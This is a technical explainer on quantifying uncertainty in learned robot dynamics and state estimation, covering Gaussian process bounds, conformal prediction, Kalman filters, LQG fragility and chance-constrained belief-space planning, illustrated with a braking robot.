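The column y holds the N measurements, and the column c(x) holds the kernel values between x and each measured point. K is the N × N table of kernel values between the measured points, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. These formulas assume that the function averages zero before any data arrive, which suits a correction to a physics model.

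Suppose the robot uses a Gaussian process (GP) to learn how its deceleration at each speed differs from the 4 m/s² predicted by its physics model. The GP has a prior standard deviation of s = 1 m/s², a length-scale of l = 0.5 m/s and a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.5 m/s². A single test at 1 m/s gives a deceleration of 3.5 m/s², a difference of −0.5 m/s². The GP then predicts a correction of −0.40 m/s² at that speed, with a standard deviation of 0.45 m/s². At 2 m/s, two length-scales away, it predicts a correction of −0.05 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.99 m/s². Far from the data, the correction approaches zero, leaving the physics model's prediction, and the standard deviation returns to s.

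This standard deviation measures uncertainty about the underlying curve, as the interval does for the average. To predict the next stop, the engineer has to add σ² to the variance, which raises the standard deviation at 1 m/s from 0.45 to 0.67.

The measurements y do not appear in the variance formula, so for a given kernel and noise level, 20 tests that contradict one another produce the same error bar as 20 tests that agree. The measurements can affect the error bar only through the choice of s, l and σ. Engineers usually choose the values that make the data most probable and then, as *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes, hold them fixed when computing safety bounds. The bounds therefore do not account for error in these estimates.

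Whether two standard deviations are enough depends on what the error bar is for. If the true function really came from the GP's distribution, it lies within two standard deviations at any one point with 95% probability. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, explain that a safety proof needs something else. There is one fixed true function f, and the error bars must contain it at every point at once, with a probability taken over the noise in the data. Such bounds have the form

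|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β √v(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, derive a usable factor from an earlier thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

β = B + (R/σ) √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

R is an upper limit on the size of the real noise and equals its standard deviation if the noise is Gaussian. The determinant det grows as tests accumulate. B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that the kernel can build. The norm is large when a function takes large values or changes quickly relative to its length-scale.

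For the robot's single test, with R = 0.5, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, β is 5.3. The guaranteed band for deceleration at 2 m/s then runs from −1.3 to 9.2 m/s². The negative values would mean that the brakes speed the robot up, and since the band doesn't rule them out, the slow test by itself doesn't justify any margin for a fast stop.

With more data, the band can become useful. In the 2021 experiments, 50 samples gave β between 4.2 and 5.0 for δ from 10% down to 0.01%, and the band contained the true function in every run that used the right kernel. Fiedler and colleagues also simulated a mass on a spring with an unknown friction force. With 100 nearly noise-free samples spread over the whole range of speeds, the learned bound left the controller far more room than the original assumption that the force could be anything from −7 to 7.

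### When the error bars are wrong

The main objection to Gaussian process (GP) error bars in safety work is that they fail far from the data or when the prior assumptions are wrong, and that the proofs depend on a number nobody knows. Much of the evidence comes from the researchers who developed the bounds.

In practice, engineers often replace β with a constant such as 2 or 3. Fiedler and colleagues tested the value 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drawing 10,000 data sets for each. They gave the GP the correct kernel, so only the factor was unjustified. On average, the error bars failed to contain the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The number of failures varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The test was demanding because the samples came from the interval 0 to 1, but the error bars were checked from −2 to 2. Far from the samples, the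 GP's two-standard-deviation bar depends only on s, regardless of the function's values there. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often the shortcut fails in well-sampled regions, but it does show the risk of using the shortcut to decide whether to enter a new region.

The SafeOpt algorithm tries out controller settings and uses error bars to avoid unsafe ones. On one test function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs still tried an unsafe setting.

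Assuming too long a length-scale can break even the proper bound. In the 2021 experiments, the researchers generated 50 functions with a length-scale of 0.2 but set the GP's length-scale to 0.5. The bound then exceeded its allowed failure rate for 2 of the functions at δ = 10% and for 13 at δ = 0.01%. Assuming too short a length-scale keeps the bound valid but can widen the error bars. The researchers also proved a version that allows for a wrong kernel, and it contained every function in every run. But its average width was about 95 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is too wide to be of much use to a controller. None of these failures appeared when the researchers generated the functions by the more common method, so a bound can pass a simulation merely because the test functions were easy.

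Choosing B is the deeper difficulty. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive it from what they know about a machine. An engineer can say how heavy a robot is or how quickly its brakes could plausibly fade, but not what norm its braking curve has in an abstract function space.

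They instead base safety on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function changes, and a hard limit on the noise. Suppose the robot's deceleration changes by at most 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, and the test result is off by at most 0.3 m/s². The single test of 3.5 m/s² at 1 m/s then guarantees a deceleration of at least 3.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 2.7 m/s² at 2 m/s, so the robot needs at most 0.74 m to stop. An engineer can argue about these two limits in physical terms, but they can still be wrong, and Gaussian noise has no hard limit. Estimating the Lipschitz constant by experiment doesn't solve the problem, because the experiments would have to be safe before the constant is known.

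Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate B from data instead. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements, computes the norm of each and takes a value near the largest. They proved that this value exceeds the true function's norm with a chosen probability, and they used the method on a real inverted pendulum. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. This assumption is no easier to check than B itself, but an estimate that responds to the data is probably better than a fixed guess.

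Other work handles noise better. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared several bounds in a safe-control test that assumed B = 1, and Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate. For the braking robot, the Lipschitz approach looks like the best of these because a brake engineer could justify its numbers.

### Ensembles of neural networks

Exact GPs become slow as data accumulate, since the cost of fitting one grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Neural networks handle large data sets better, but an ordinary network gives a prediction with no error bar. An ensemble supplies one by training several networks on the same task from different random starting points, often with a different random sample of the data for each. Every network predicts a mean and a noise variance, and the total variance is

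average of the predicted noise variances + variance of the predicted means

If five networks predict decelerations of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 m/s², each with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the combined standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.02) = 0.52 m/s². The 0.25 is the noise variance, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the 0.02 is the variance among the five predictions, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

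This error bar is right only if the networks' predictions differ wherever they are wrong, and training doesn't ensure that. The networks share a design and much of their data, so they can make the same mistakes. If all five learned from dry floors and have no input that shows whether a floor is wet, they will all predict about 4 m/s² on a wet floor where the robot manages only 2.5. A GP whose only input is speed would fail in the same way. However, a GP bound comes with stated conditions under which it holds, while the spread of an ensemble is a heuristic that engineers have to test against held-out data.

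### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does that testing systematically and turns the errors on held-out data into an error bound, whatever model made the predictions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, apply it to learned dynamics because fast approximations of GPs tend to understate their variance. The basic method has five steps:

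1. Set aside n tests that played no part in fitting the model.
2. Give each test a score, such as the absolute difference between the measured and predicted values.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a miss rate α and find the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the quantile.
5. For a new case, take the model's prediction plus or minus the quantile.

The robot's nominal deceleration of 4.0 m/s² was set before the 20 brake tests, so all 20 can serve as held-out data. Each test's score is the absolute error between the measured and nominal deceleration. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest, the position for α = 5% is 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20, the largest score. If that error was 1.0 m/s², the interval for the next stop's deceleration is 3.0 to 5.0 m/s².

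The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 20 tests and the next stop is equally likely. The next stop's error is then equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so the probability that it exceeds all the others is at most 1/21, or 4.8%. The guarantee doesn't require normally distributed errors, a kernel or a correct model, although a bad model produces large errors and therefore a wide interval.

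At α = 1% the position is 21, but there are only 20 scores, so the method gives no finite bound. A finite bound requires at least 99 tests for a 1% risk and 9,999 for a 0.01% risk. The t-distribution gave bounds at those levels from 20 tests only by assuming the shape of the tail.

The 95% probability is taken over both the draw of the held-out tests and the next stop. An unlucky set of 20 tests gives an interval that is too narrow, and the same interval is used for every later stop. About one in eight sets of 20 tests produces an interval that covers less than 90% of future stops. The probability is also an average over conditions. If one stop in ten is on a wet floor, an interval can reach 95% coverage by covering every dry stop and only half of the wet ones.

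A learning robot breaks exchangeability, because it updates its model and its new actions take it to states unlike those in the old data. Zhou and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts α during operation. After a miss it lowers α, which widens the next interval, and after a success it raises α slightly. (They write that raising α enlarges the interval, but under their formula it shrinks it.) This rule keeps the long-run share of misses near the target, but their safety theorem requires a stated probability at each step, a stronger property that the rule alone doesn't provide. The rule also widens the interval only after a miss, which for the braking robot could be a collision.

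### A quadcopter with a learned correction

*Efficient sparse GP-MPC with accurate mean and variance propagation* (Badakis, Lazar and Tóth, 2026) tested a GP correction on a Crazyflie 2.1, a very small quadcopter. The controller used model predictive control (MPC), which means it planned a short sequence of actions with its model, carried out the first and planned again. Each plan covered 12 steps of 20 ms, so the controller had to finish each plan within 20 ms.

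The physics model predicted the drone's position, velocity and orientation, and three GPs corrected the predicted acceleration along the three axes. To save time, the researchers used sparse GPs, which replace the full data set with a few representative points. Four points per GP were enough, since adding more did not improve tracking in simulation.

The drone had to follow a figure-eight, both in simulation and in real flights. In simulation, the physics model left out air drag. For the real flights, the researchers attached a small screw to the drone to change its mass and balance.

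| Test | Data used to train the GPs | Typical error, physics only | Typical error with GPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (three dimensions) | flight along a random path | 230 mm | 28–35 mm |
| Real flight (horizontal only) | flight along the same figure-eight | 156 mm | 85–87 mm |

The correction clearly helped. The simulation gives better evidence that the correction carries over to new manoeuvres, because the GPs were trained on one path and tested on another. However, the missing physics was simple. The real drone repeated the path used to train its GPs, so the 45% improvement shows that they had learned the screw's effect on that path.

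The researchers also wanted the controller to use the GPs' variance to tighten its limits where the model was less certain. Recomputing the variance within each plan took up to 539 ms in simulation, so on the real drone they reused variances from the previous plan. With a faster way of solving the planning problem, this took 2.9 ms. Treating the variance more fully made almost no difference to the tracking error in simulation, but it had little chance to matter because the task had no obstacles or position limits. Badakis and colleagues did not measure how often the real motion stayed within the predicted error bars.

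## Why is it not enough to act on the best estimate of the state?

A robot that does not know its state has to compute a belief, which is a probability distribution over its possible states, and use it to choose an action. The simplest method is to act as if the mean of the belief were the true state. This policy is optimal under certain conditions, but they don't hold when the robot has to avoid a wall. Even when they do hold, the policy can be extremely sensitive to errors in the dynamics model.

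### Predict, then correct

The robot updates its belief in two steps. It first uses the dynamics model to predict where it will be:

predicted belief(next state) = sum over all states of P(next state | state, action) × belief(state)

It then corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule when an observation arrives:

new belief(state) = P(observation | state) × predicted belief(state) / P(observation)

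The denominator is the same for every state and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For continuous states the sum becomes an integral, which usually has no exact formula. The main exception is a system with linear dynamics, linear observations and Gaussian noise. Its belief stays Gaussian, so the robot only has to track a mean and a variance. The Kalman filter does this. For the braking robot's distance from the wall, with process noise of variance Q and sensor noise of variance R, the steps are:

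- Predict: subtract vΔt from the mean and add Q to the variance P.
- Compute the gain: K = P/(P + R).
- Correct: add K × (reading − mean) to the mean and multiply P by 1 − K.

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the range reading has its usual standard deviation of 0.2 m. The gain is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.69, so the estimate moves 69% of the way from the prediction to the reading. If the robot predicts 1.00 m and reads 0.80 m, its new estimate is 0.86 m. The variance falls to 0.31 × 0.09 = 0.028, which gives a standard deviation of 0.17 m, smaller than that of either the prediction or the reading.

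If the robot takes ten readings a second, with process noise of 0.1 m between them, the gain settles at 0.39. The standard deviation after each reading settles at 0.125 m, because the process noise then adds as much uncertainty as each reading removes. As with a Gaussian process, the reported uncertainty does not depend on the values of the readings.

### Beliefs with more than one peak

For mildly curved dynamics, engineers use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces each curve with its tangent at the current mean. The filter still describes the belief with a single peak, though some beliefs have several. Vahs and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves along a line and is equally likely to start anywhere between −1 and 1. Its only sensor reports whether it is within 0.1 of the origin. If the first report is "no", the robot must be to the left or right of that region, but the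 mean of its belief is still 0, where the robot cannot be.

A particle filter handles such cases by representing the belief as many possible states, called particles. It moves each particle with the dynamics model and a separate random draw of the process noise. When an observation arrives, it weights each particle by the probability of that observation if the particle were the true state. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so unlikely particles tend to disappear and likely ones tend to be duplicated. Vahs and colleagues use 2,000 particles in the example. The robot drifts to the right, and shortly after four seconds, once its sensor has detected the region, the filter places it within 0.1 of the mean with 95% probability. They use the same kind of filter on a real floating platform that locates itself by bumping into walls.

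The particle approximation becomes exact only as the number of particles grows without limit. With 2,000 particles, a 0.01% risk corresponds to a fifth of a particle, so counting particles cannot confirm that a risk is that small.

### When the mean is all the robot needs

Certainty equivalence means finding the best policy for a robot that observes its state exactly, then applying that policy to the state estimate. *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory and active inference* (2018) connects the idea to econometrics papers by Simon (1956) and Theil (1957).

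A single step shows why it can be optimal. Let x be the robot's displacement from a target and let its action u move it to x + u + noise. The cost is the square of the new displacement plus ru², where r is the price of effort. If the belief has mean x̂ and variance P, the expected cost is

(x̂ + u)² + P + Q + ru²

The robot's choice of u does not affect P or Q, so its best action is −x̂/(1 + r), the same action it would take if it knew that x equalled x̂. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) extends the argument to many steps, again by completing the square.

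Acting on the best estimate is optimal when the dynamics and observations are linear, the cost is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian, and there are no limits on the state or the action. Control engineers call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. The argument over many steps also requires that the estimation error not depend on the controller's actions. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that early proofs for continuous time often assumed this without showing it. They also prove that the result holds for many kinds of non-Gaussian noise if the controller uses the exact mean of the belief, which a Kalman filter no longer provides in those cases.

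A weaker result, the general form of the separation principle, covers far more problems. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), a designer can split a controller into an estimator and a rule for choosing actions without losing performance, provided the estimator passes the whole belief to the rule. The rule can use the mean alone only in special cases such as LQG.

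Elsewhere, certainty equivalence may still be good enough. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) bound the loss from using it when costs and dynamics change gradually with the state, in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*. For a single decision, the loss is at most twice the amount by which the expected estimation error can change the cost. If the cost changes by at most 10 s per metre and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17 m (an average error of 0.13 m), the policy loses at most 2.7 s. They add that such a policy never makes a measurement that adds to the cost, because it treats its estimate as exact.

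### The wall

The consequences of a stopping error change abruptly at a wall. A robot that stops 1 cm short loses a tenth of a second creeping forward, but if it needs 1 cm more than the available distance to stop, it hits the wall.

Suppose the robot brakes when its estimated distance to the wall equals 0.67 m, its stopping distance on the worst floor. If its belief is a correct Gaussian, the true distance is below 0.67 m half the time, so on that floor the robot hits the wall on about half its trips. Updating the estimate more often does not help, because the belief at the moment of braking already includes every earlier reading. A better sensor reduces the speed of the collisions but not how often they happen. When the estimate is one standard deviation too long, the robot hits the wall at 1.0 m/s if the standard deviation is 0.17 m, and at 0.35 m/s if it is 0.02 m.

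The robot needs the spread of its belief as well as the mean, because its safety margin depends on the spread. With a standard deviation of 0.17 m, a margin of 2.33 × 0.17 = 0.39 m limits the risk to 1% per stop. A single raw reading required a margin of 0.47 m, so the filter reduces creeping by about 0.8 s per trip, as long as the standard deviation it reports is right.

### Doyle's counterexample

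Even without a wall, and with every LQG condition met, the optimal controller is optimal only for its designer's model. Engineers measure its tolerance for model error with stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the actuator's effect can change before errors grow instead of dying out. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of one oscillation, that the feedback loop can have before the same happens. A linear-quadratic regulator, the version that observes the full state exactly, has a guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees and gain margin of a factor of two.

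Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what guarantees remain when a Kalman filter supplies the state. His whole abstract reads "There are none." He proved it with a system of two states:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + mu + w

observation = x₁ + measurement noise

The process noise w has intensity σ, and the measurement noise has intensity 1. The cost per unit of time is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The factor m is the actuator's strength, which the designer assumes is exactly 1.

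The optimal action is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the observation and its prediction, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). For errors to die out, two expressions must both be positive:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

1 + (1 − m)df

The second becomes negative once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df).

| q and σ | d and f | The system is unstable if the actuator is stronger than assumed by more than |
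|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.0096% |

The filter assumes that m is 1 when it predicts the effect of each action, and the two gains multiply any discrepancy. Exact state measurements remove the problem. *no gain margins lqg* (2017), a worked version of the example, shows that the regulator without a filter is then stable whenever m is at least 4/f, which in the last row means any strength from 4% of the assumed value upwards. Even the gentlest LQG design, with q and σ close to zero, fails if the actuator is 6.25% stronger than assumed. For comparison, the floor changes the braking robot's deceleration by 25% in either direction.

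Doyle's example shows only that poor margins are possible, and he concluded that designers must check each controller. But the problem also occurs in real systems. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) computed optimal LQG controllers for aligning the mirrors of the LIGO observatory, using a model fitted to its measured noise. Every controller had a phase margin below 10 degrees, while engineers usually want at least 30. MacMillan and McCuller had to add an explicit limit on how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances, which sacrificed some optimality. Doyle suggested improving the margins by designing the filter as if there were extra process noise.

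Collecting data to improve the model helps, but fragile systems need a lot of data. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller built on an estimated model stays stable, and that its extra cost grows only with the square of the model error, once that error is below a threshold that depends on the system. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on the extra cost that applies to every learning algorithm once it has enough data. In the paper's variant of Doyle's example, making both the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort 100 times smaller raises the amount of data needed for the same extra cost about 1,000-fold. Changing the learning algorithm cannot avoid this, though better-designed experiments can make each run more informative.

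### Overconfident filters

A filter is overconfident when its actual errors are larger than the standard deviation it reports. The usual cause is a wrong noise model. If a stationary robot averages 100 readings, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 m, a filter that assumes independent errors reports a standard deviation of 0.2/√100 = 0.02 m. But if all the readings share an offset of 0.1 m, the estimate is off by about five times that amount.

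Noise that changes with the state has a similar effect. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) models learned vision systems, whose errors depend on where the robot is, by adding a noise term proportional to the quantity measured. Suppose the braking robot's sensor has an extra random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the distance, and the robot predicts that it is 3 m from the wall, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A filter that assumes only the fixed 0.2 m of sensor noise uses a gain of 0.69 and calculates a standard deviation of 0.17 m for the error in its estimate, but the actual figure is 0.27 m. A safety margin meant to limit the risk to 1% would then allow about 7%. The filter that Walia and colleagues use lowers the gain to 0.41 and correctly calculates a standard deviation of 0.23 m.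 They note that probability bounds derived for fixed noise, including those behind some safety filters, do not hold for a sensor like this.

### What innovation checks can detect

The innovation is the difference between a reading and its prediction. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues state that when the model is right, a settled Kalman filter's innovations are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and a known variance. For a single distance reading, the variance is P + R. An engineer can therefore divide each squared innovation by P + R and check that the average is close to 1. If the model is right, the average over 100 readings should lie between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases.

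In the example with the 10% error, the expected average is 1.7. If it stayed at that level and the innovations were independent, a test on 100 readings would detect the fault 96% of the time, but a test on 10 readings only 28% of the time.

The order of the innovations matters as well as their size. Suppose the range sensor sticks at 3.0 m while the robot drives at 2 m/s and takes ten readings a second. With a steady-state gain of 0.39, the filter's estimate settles at 2.69 m. Each innovation is then 0.51 m, or two standard deviations, so a rule that rejects single readings beyond three standard deviations never triggers. But the innovations all have the same sign, so after five stuck readings their average is 3.2 standard errors from zero, and the robot still has 2 m to stop.

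Correlation between innovations can also reveal errors that don't show up in their size. Suppose the designer has swapped the two uncertainties, so that the prediction is actually accurate to 0.2 m and the sensor to 0.3 m. P + R is still 0.13 and the filter still reports 0.17 m, but its actual error is 0.22 m because it gives the sensor too much weight. A check on the average size of the innovations would miss this error, but successive innovations would be correlated.

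A failed check does not identify the cause. *Extended Kalman filter -- Koopman operator for tractable stochastic optimal control* (2024) notes that an extended Kalman filter's innovations need not be independent or average zero, so the failure may come from the tangent approximation rather than the sensor. Passing the check does not rule out rare errors, because a hundred ordinary innovations provide almost no evidence about errors that occur once in 10,000 readings. The check also cannot detect a constant offset in the range sensor. If the offset is 0.1 m, the filter places the wall 0.1 m too far away and predicts every later reading correctly, so its innovations look normal. Detecting the offset takes independent information, such as a second sensor or a reading taken at a known distance.

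## How can a planner weigh progress, safety and the need for information?

A robot can detect a constant offset in its range sensor by taking a reading at a known distance, but it may have to drive somewhere first. The trip takes time and may lead past obstacles. A planner therefore has to weigh progress towards the goal, the risk of failure and what the robot will learn on the way.

### Turning a risk budget into distances

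Chance-constrained trajectory planning deals with progress and safety. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, predict the probability distribution of a vehicle's future state and choose a path that keeps the probability of failure below a threshold. For linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, the method has four steps:

1. Predict the mean and covariance of the state at each step of the plan.
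2. Give each step and each obstacle a share δ of the permitted risk, with the shares adding up to no more than the total.
3. Convert each share into a distance margin.
4. Find the cheapest path whose mean stays outside all the margins.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, give the margin for a flat wall, which can be written as

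m(δ) = √(2 hᵀΣh) × erf⁻¹(1 − 2δ)

Σ is the covariance of the position and h is a unit vector pointing at the wall, so hᵀΣh is the variance in that direction. The function erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian error function. The braking robot's filtered estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17 m, so a share of 1% gives the 0.39 m margin found earlier.

Step 2 relies on the union bound, so the true risk can be lower than the budget, and as low as 1/N of it if all N constraints always fail together. Ono and colleagues expect the gap to be small in most problems, which seems optimistic for the fixed pillar described earlier.

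How the planner divides the allowed risk along a path affects how efficient the path is. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing car, which saves time by cutting close to the wall at a corner but not on a straight. A good plan therefore puts most of the risk at the corner.

The same applies to the braking robot if it makes two stops per trip and may take a 1% risk in total. Say it must creep across the remaining gap at 0.1 m/s after the first stop but can cross it at 1 m/s after the second. Splitting the risk equally gives a margin of 0.43 m at both stops and 4.7 s of travel across the gaps. The best split allows 0.93% at the first stop and 0.07% at the second, with margins of 0.39 m and 0.53 m, and reduces this time to 4.4 s. The gain is small because Gaussian tails are thin, so even large changes in risk change the margins only slightly. Cutting the risk at the second stop to a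 seventh adds only 10 cm to the margin there.

Obstacles make step 4 much harder. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, the vehicle must be beyond at least one of its four sides at each time step, so a ten-step plan has 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of sides. Blackmore and colleagues use branch and bound, which discards a group of combinations when even an optimistic estimate of the group's best path is worse than the best path found so far.

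Equal shares also waste more of the risk budget here. With ten steps and two rectangular obstacles, there are 80 constraints, so dividing 1% equally gives each 0.0125%. But *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) points out that constraints the plan does not rely on need no share of the risk. If the plan relies on one side of each obstacle at each step, only 20 constraints matter and each can have 0.05%, which lowers the margin from 3.66 to 3.29 standard deviations.

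Ono and colleagues tested several methods on 100 problems with a randomly placed square obstacle, ten time steps and a risk limit of 1%. They measured each method's expected squared control effort and estimated its actual risk by simulation.

| Method | Computing time | Actual risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized shares, with feedback | 55 s | 0.96% | 0.666 |
| Optimized shares, without feedback | 25 s | 0.95% | 0.672 |
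| Equal shares | 0.4 s | 0.02% | 0.726 |
| Particle control, 100 particles | 42 s | 12.4% | 0.635 |

Splitting the permitted risk into equal shares used about a fiftieth of it and made the plan's objective value 9% worse. For many robots that would be acceptable in return for a plan in under half a second. *A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) describes particle control, which replaces the distribution with random samples. This method doesn't need Gaussian noise, but with only 100 samples the optimizer could find paths that avoided failure in the samples and failed in 12% of other cases.

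Planners of this kind often take less risk than they are allowed. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) notes that the observed risk in several earlier studies was far below the specified limit, and proposes reassessing each trajectory's risk after planning. If the planner assumes the wrong distribution, however, the actual risk can exceed the limit. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) therefore applies the total risk budget to the worst-case collision probability over a set of possible distributions. If that set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, the margins grow as steeply as the Cantelli margins did for the range sensor.

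### Moving away from the goal to see better

The linear-Gaussian planners above predict the same covariance for every path, so they cannot favor a path for its better sensor readings. In the light-dark problem, for example, a robot must reach a goal in the dark, where its position readings are poor. The readings improve near a light in the other direction, but these planners do not account for the benefit of going there first.

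Platt, Tedrake and colleagues (2010), in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, simulated a version in which the goal is at x = 0 and the light is at x = 5. The variance of a reading is ½(5 − x)², which is 12.5 at the goal and 0.125 at x = 4.5, so one reading at x = 4.5 gives as much information as 100 readings at the goal. The robot's initial belief about its position had a mean of x = 2 and a variance of 5. Its plan was to move away from the goal to x = 5, stay there for a while and then turn back toward the goal.

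An action can change both the state and how well the controller will later know the state. Control theorists call this the dual effect of control, a name that goes back to Alexander Feldbaum's work in the early 1960s. LQG problems have no dual effect because the estimation error doesn't depend on the actions, so acting on the mean is optimal. In the light-dark problem, a robot that treated its mean as exact would go straight to the goal and not know whether it had arrived.

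Belief-space planning includes the dual effect by treating the belief as the state to be controlled. The obstacle is that future beliefs depend on readings the robot has not taken yet. Platt and colleagues assume, for planning only, that each reading will be the most likely one, which for their filter is the reading it predicts. The mean then follows the dynamics model with no correction, and the variance shrinks by the Kalman formula. In one dimension without process noise, this gives

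next mean = f(mean, action)

next variance = P − P²/(P + W)

where P is the present variance and W is the variance of a reading at the predicted position. An ordinary trajectory optimizer can now search for actions that minimize movement and effort plus a penalty on the final variance. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to find a puck with a laser that measured one distance at a time. The optimizer produced a plan that moved the laser up and down in front of the puck, reducing the uncertainty in one direction and then the other, although nobody had programmed a scanning motion.

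Real readings differ from the predicted ones, so the robot replans whenever the mean of its state estimate strays too far from the plan. Platt and colleagues prove that it needs only a finite number of new plans. A reading can move the mean a long way only if the filter's gain is large, and such a reading also removes a sizeable amount of variance. After a finite number of these readings, too little variance is left for another large move. The proof assumes bounded readings, no process noise and a planner that always finds a plan.

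The braking robot shows why process noise matters. Suppose its position estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17 m and it will get no more range readings before it brakes. Detouring to a marker behind it would reduce the standard deviation to 0.02 m but take 2 s. At a 1% risk, the detour reduces the margin from 0.39 m to 0.05 m and saves 3.4 s of creeping, a net gain of 1.4 s. Now suppose the wheels slip and add 0.1 m of process noise in each of ten steps on the way to the wall. The standard deviation at the wall is then 0.32 m with the detour and 0.36 m without it. The detour now saves only 0.9 s of creeping, less than the 2 s it takes, so the robot should skip it.

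Planning on the most likely reading reduces safety because, as Platt and colleagues acknowledge, methods that assume one outcome and then replan cannot hedge against unlikely but very bad outcomes. Their method plans to gain information, but its cost function does not limit the probability of a collision. The method would suit a robot that can safely be wrong for a few steps better than one approaching a wall at 2 m/s.

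### Searching a tree of beliefs

A planner that considered every possible reading could hedge properly, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 5 actions and 10 possible readings, ten steps give 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, different histories. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. Platt and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that POMDPs with a limited number of steps are PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

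Online tree search looks at a small sample of these histories. Starting from the current belief, it simulates many random runs and stores them in a tree whose branches alternate between actions and readings. It averages the reward that followed each action and tries promising actions more often. After a fixed time, the robot carries out the best first action, takes a real reading and searches again. The planner gathers information without a special reward for doing so, because actions that lead to useful readings also lead to higher rewards later in the tree.

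In a constrained POMDP, the agent also has a budget for expected cost. Planners can enforce it with an adjustable multiplier on cost, as in a constrained MDP. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) describes how the algorithm CC-POMCP updates this multiplier between simulations during the search. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, extended this method to continuous actions and readings, where two simulated runs would otherwise almost never share a branch. Their algorithms limit the number of branches at each point in the tree and add more only as visits to that point accumulate.

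This way of searching distorts the safety estimate. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) points out that the averages include many bad actions tried only for exploration. Suppose that after some sensor reading the robot could take either a safe action or one that is certain to cause a crash, and the search tries the second in 10% of its runs. The estimated crash risk is then 10%, although the robot would always choose the safe action. The search may therefore reject a good plan, and the error shrinks only as the search explores less.

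### Separating the three jobs

Vahs and colleagues argue that a single search is the wrong design for robots, because its three tasks need different time steps. Avoiding a collision takes quick corrections, whereas locating the robot may take a long sequence of moves. A search that looks 20 steps ahead covers only 2 s with steps of 0.1 s. With steps of 1 s it covers 20 s, but the robot goes a full second between corrections. So they use three controllers. A goal-seeking controller acts on the mean of the belief, and an information-gathering controller modifies its action. A safety filter then makes the smallest change needed to keep a chosen share of the particles out of danger until the next measurement.

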